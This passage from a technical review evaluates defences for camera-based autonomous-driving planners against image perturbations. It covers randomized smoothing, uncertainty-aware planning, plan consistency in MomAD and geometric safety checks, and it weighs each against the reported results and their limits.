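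On a data-centre GPU, each update takes 19.9 milliseconds on average and 47.2 milliseconds for UniAD. The correction also takes time to build up. In the three models with results over time, it recovered nothing in the first five frames of a scene, or about 2.5 seconds at nuScenes' two labelled frames per second. It is therefore better suited to a dirty lens than to a sudden flash of sunlight. The nuScenes tests reset the model after each scene of about 20 seconds, so they cannot show whether small updates would add up to a harmful change over an hour. A car that keeps adjusting its model's weights also no longer runs exactly the model that its developer tested.

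### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing leaves the weights alone. It runs the model on $N$ copies of the input, each with different random noise $\epsilon_i$, and averages the outputs:

$$g(x)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\epsilon_i).$$

An adversarial pattern depends on precise pixel values, so added noise can disrupt it. Smoothing also limits how quickly the output can change. If an output coordinate always lies within a range of width $R$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact average satisfies

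$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le\frac{R\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. For a whole camera image, this guarantee is useless. Changing each of the 786,432 values in DiffusionDrive's input by 8 grey levels makes $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ about 7,100. With $R=10$ m and $\sigma=30$, the formula allows a shift of about 940 m, although the coordinate can never move more than 10 m anyway. Smoothing might still work in practice, but only experiments could show it.

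In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) test a defence for models that predict how other road users will move. The attacker slightly alters a vehicle's past path to spoil the prediction, and the defence averages over 20 noisy copies of the input. Because these models take past positions as input instead of images, the driving experiments do not settle whether a fault can be caught or corrected in camera-based models.

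The effect of smoothing depended strongly on the model. For the predictor Trajectron++ on German roundabouts, an attack limited to 0.25 m raised the average displacement error (ADE) from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. The best form of smoothing kept the error under attack to 0.49 m, but it required training with noise and raised the error without an attack to 0.38 m, about three times the original. In one setting, stronger noise without retraining raised the error under attack to 10.6 m. For another predictor, ADAPT, light smoothing slightly reduced the error on the same data both with and without an attack. The abstract's claim that smoothing does not compromise accuracy without an attack is therefore too general, and Schumann and colleagues note the exception for Trajectron++.

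Averaging complete paths could be dangerous, because the average of a path that passes a parked van and one that stops behind it may run into the van. A candidate-scoring planner could avoid this by averaging each candidate's scores and then choosing one candidate.

Running the planner twenty times in sequence would also increase the planning time from 20 milliseconds to 0.4 seconds, though parallel hardware could shorten this. The planner must also tolerate the added noise, and noise at σ = 30 moved nearly half of Alpamayo R1's plans past the threshold.

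### Planning around uncertain ground

A planner can also avoid places where its perception is unsure. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, train a camera-based model to draw a map of the ground and to predict a range of possible class scores for every spot. The model draws samples from that range and averages them to get the probability $p$ that the spot is drivable. It then computes a safety score

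$$S=p\,(1-H)+0.5\,H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of $p$ in bits, from 0 for certainty to 1 at $p=0.5$. A spot with $p=0.99$ scores 0.95, while one with $p=0.9$ scores only 0.71. Each candidate path receives the lowest score along its length. The planner discards paths that cross non-drivable spots and gives less weight to paths over uncertain ones.

The entropy term $H$ depends only on $p$, so $S$ always ranks two spots in the same order as $p$ does. The formula can change how much weight uncertainty gets relative to the planner's own preference, but any new information about uncertainty has to come from the sampling that produces $p$.

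Adding the uncertainty estimate to the ground map improved the EPDMS from 66.6 to 69.2 on NAVSIM's hard and safety-critical scenes. But Ryu and colleagues added no noise, fog or computed attack to the images in these tests, and their main evidence on bad weather is a single example scene. They also do not report in the main paper how much running time the method adds.

The uncertainty estimate comes from the same images as the plan, so a perturbation that makes a pavement look like road could also lower the estimated uncertainty there. Dense fog could have the opposite effect and raise uncertainty along every path. All scores would then approach 0.5, leaving the planner little basis for choosing a path, and it would need a separate rule for slowing down.

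### Staying close to the last plan

*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and Luo, 2025) describes MomAD, a planner that uses its previous plan as a reference. It first selects the candidate with the smallest Hausdorff distance from that plan, which is the largest distance from any waypoint on either path to the nearest waypoint on the other. It then combines the selected candidate with information from the previous step, generates new candidates and outputs the one with the highest score. Training adds noise to the features of detected objects and map elements.

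MomAD, which builds on SparseDrive, reduced the average distance between successive plans on nuScenes from 0.57 m to 0.54 m. In turning scenes, it reduced this distance by 0.97 m, or 33%, over a six-second plan, and lowered the collision rate by 26%. These distances measure how much the plan changes between ordinary successive frames, not how much it changes when an image is perturbed. MomAD ran at 7.8 frames a second compared with SparseDrive's 9.0, so it added about 17 milliseconds per plan.

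Keeping each new plan close to the previous one should help most against a single bad image, because the previous plan came from a good image. Under lasting glare, the previous plan contains the same error, so staying close to it can preserve the error.

Keeping a new plan consistent with the previous one can also delay a necessary reaction, especially braking. At 36 km/h, a four-second plan covers 40 m. A new plan that brakes along the same line and covers only 20 m is at a Hausdorff distance of 20 m from the first, while one that swerves 2 m to the side is only about 2 m away. A planner that always chose the candidate closest to its previous plan would therefore strongly favor swerving over braking. MomAD reduces this risk by choosing the final plan by score.

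### A separate check on the chosen path

A geometric safety check acts after the planner has made its choice. It moves the car's outline along the path and rejects the path if the outline would hit an obstacle or leave the road. It can also require enough room to stop:

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the delay before braking, $a$ the deceleration and $d$ the free distance ahead. At 36 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and firm braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 9.1 m. If a path fails the check, a candidate-scoring planner can try the next one on its list. A regression planner has no other path, so the car would have to brake.

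Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a filter of this kind for the planners they attacked. Checking eight waypoints against 50 nearby objects takes only 400 overlap tests, which add little delay. Getting independent obstacle positions is harder. If the positions come from the planner's own camera features, one image change can hide a car from both the planner and the filter. Laser or radar measurements are more independent, but fog and dust can also disturb a laser, and neither sensor can detect the color of a traffic light.

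In the closed-loop tests by Sahu and colleagues, InterFuser's safety controller is the nearest example of a separate safety check, but it relies on object and traffic-rule predictions from the same network that plans the path. In six drives with faint digital changes, InterFuser had four collisions and ran five red lights. TransFuser, which has no such controller, had 20 collisions and ran one red light under the same settings. These results are consistent with a controller that prevents collisions but depends on the network to recognise traffic lights. The evidence is weak, however, because the comparison uses two different models and one drive per setting.

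A check can also reject good plans and stop the car needlessly, which may be why InterFuser timed out on unaltered images. Each needless stop risks a collision from behind. A wider safety margin would catch more bad plans but cause more needless stops, so a fair test would count both the bad plans caught and the needless stops on the same routes, with unaltered and altered images.
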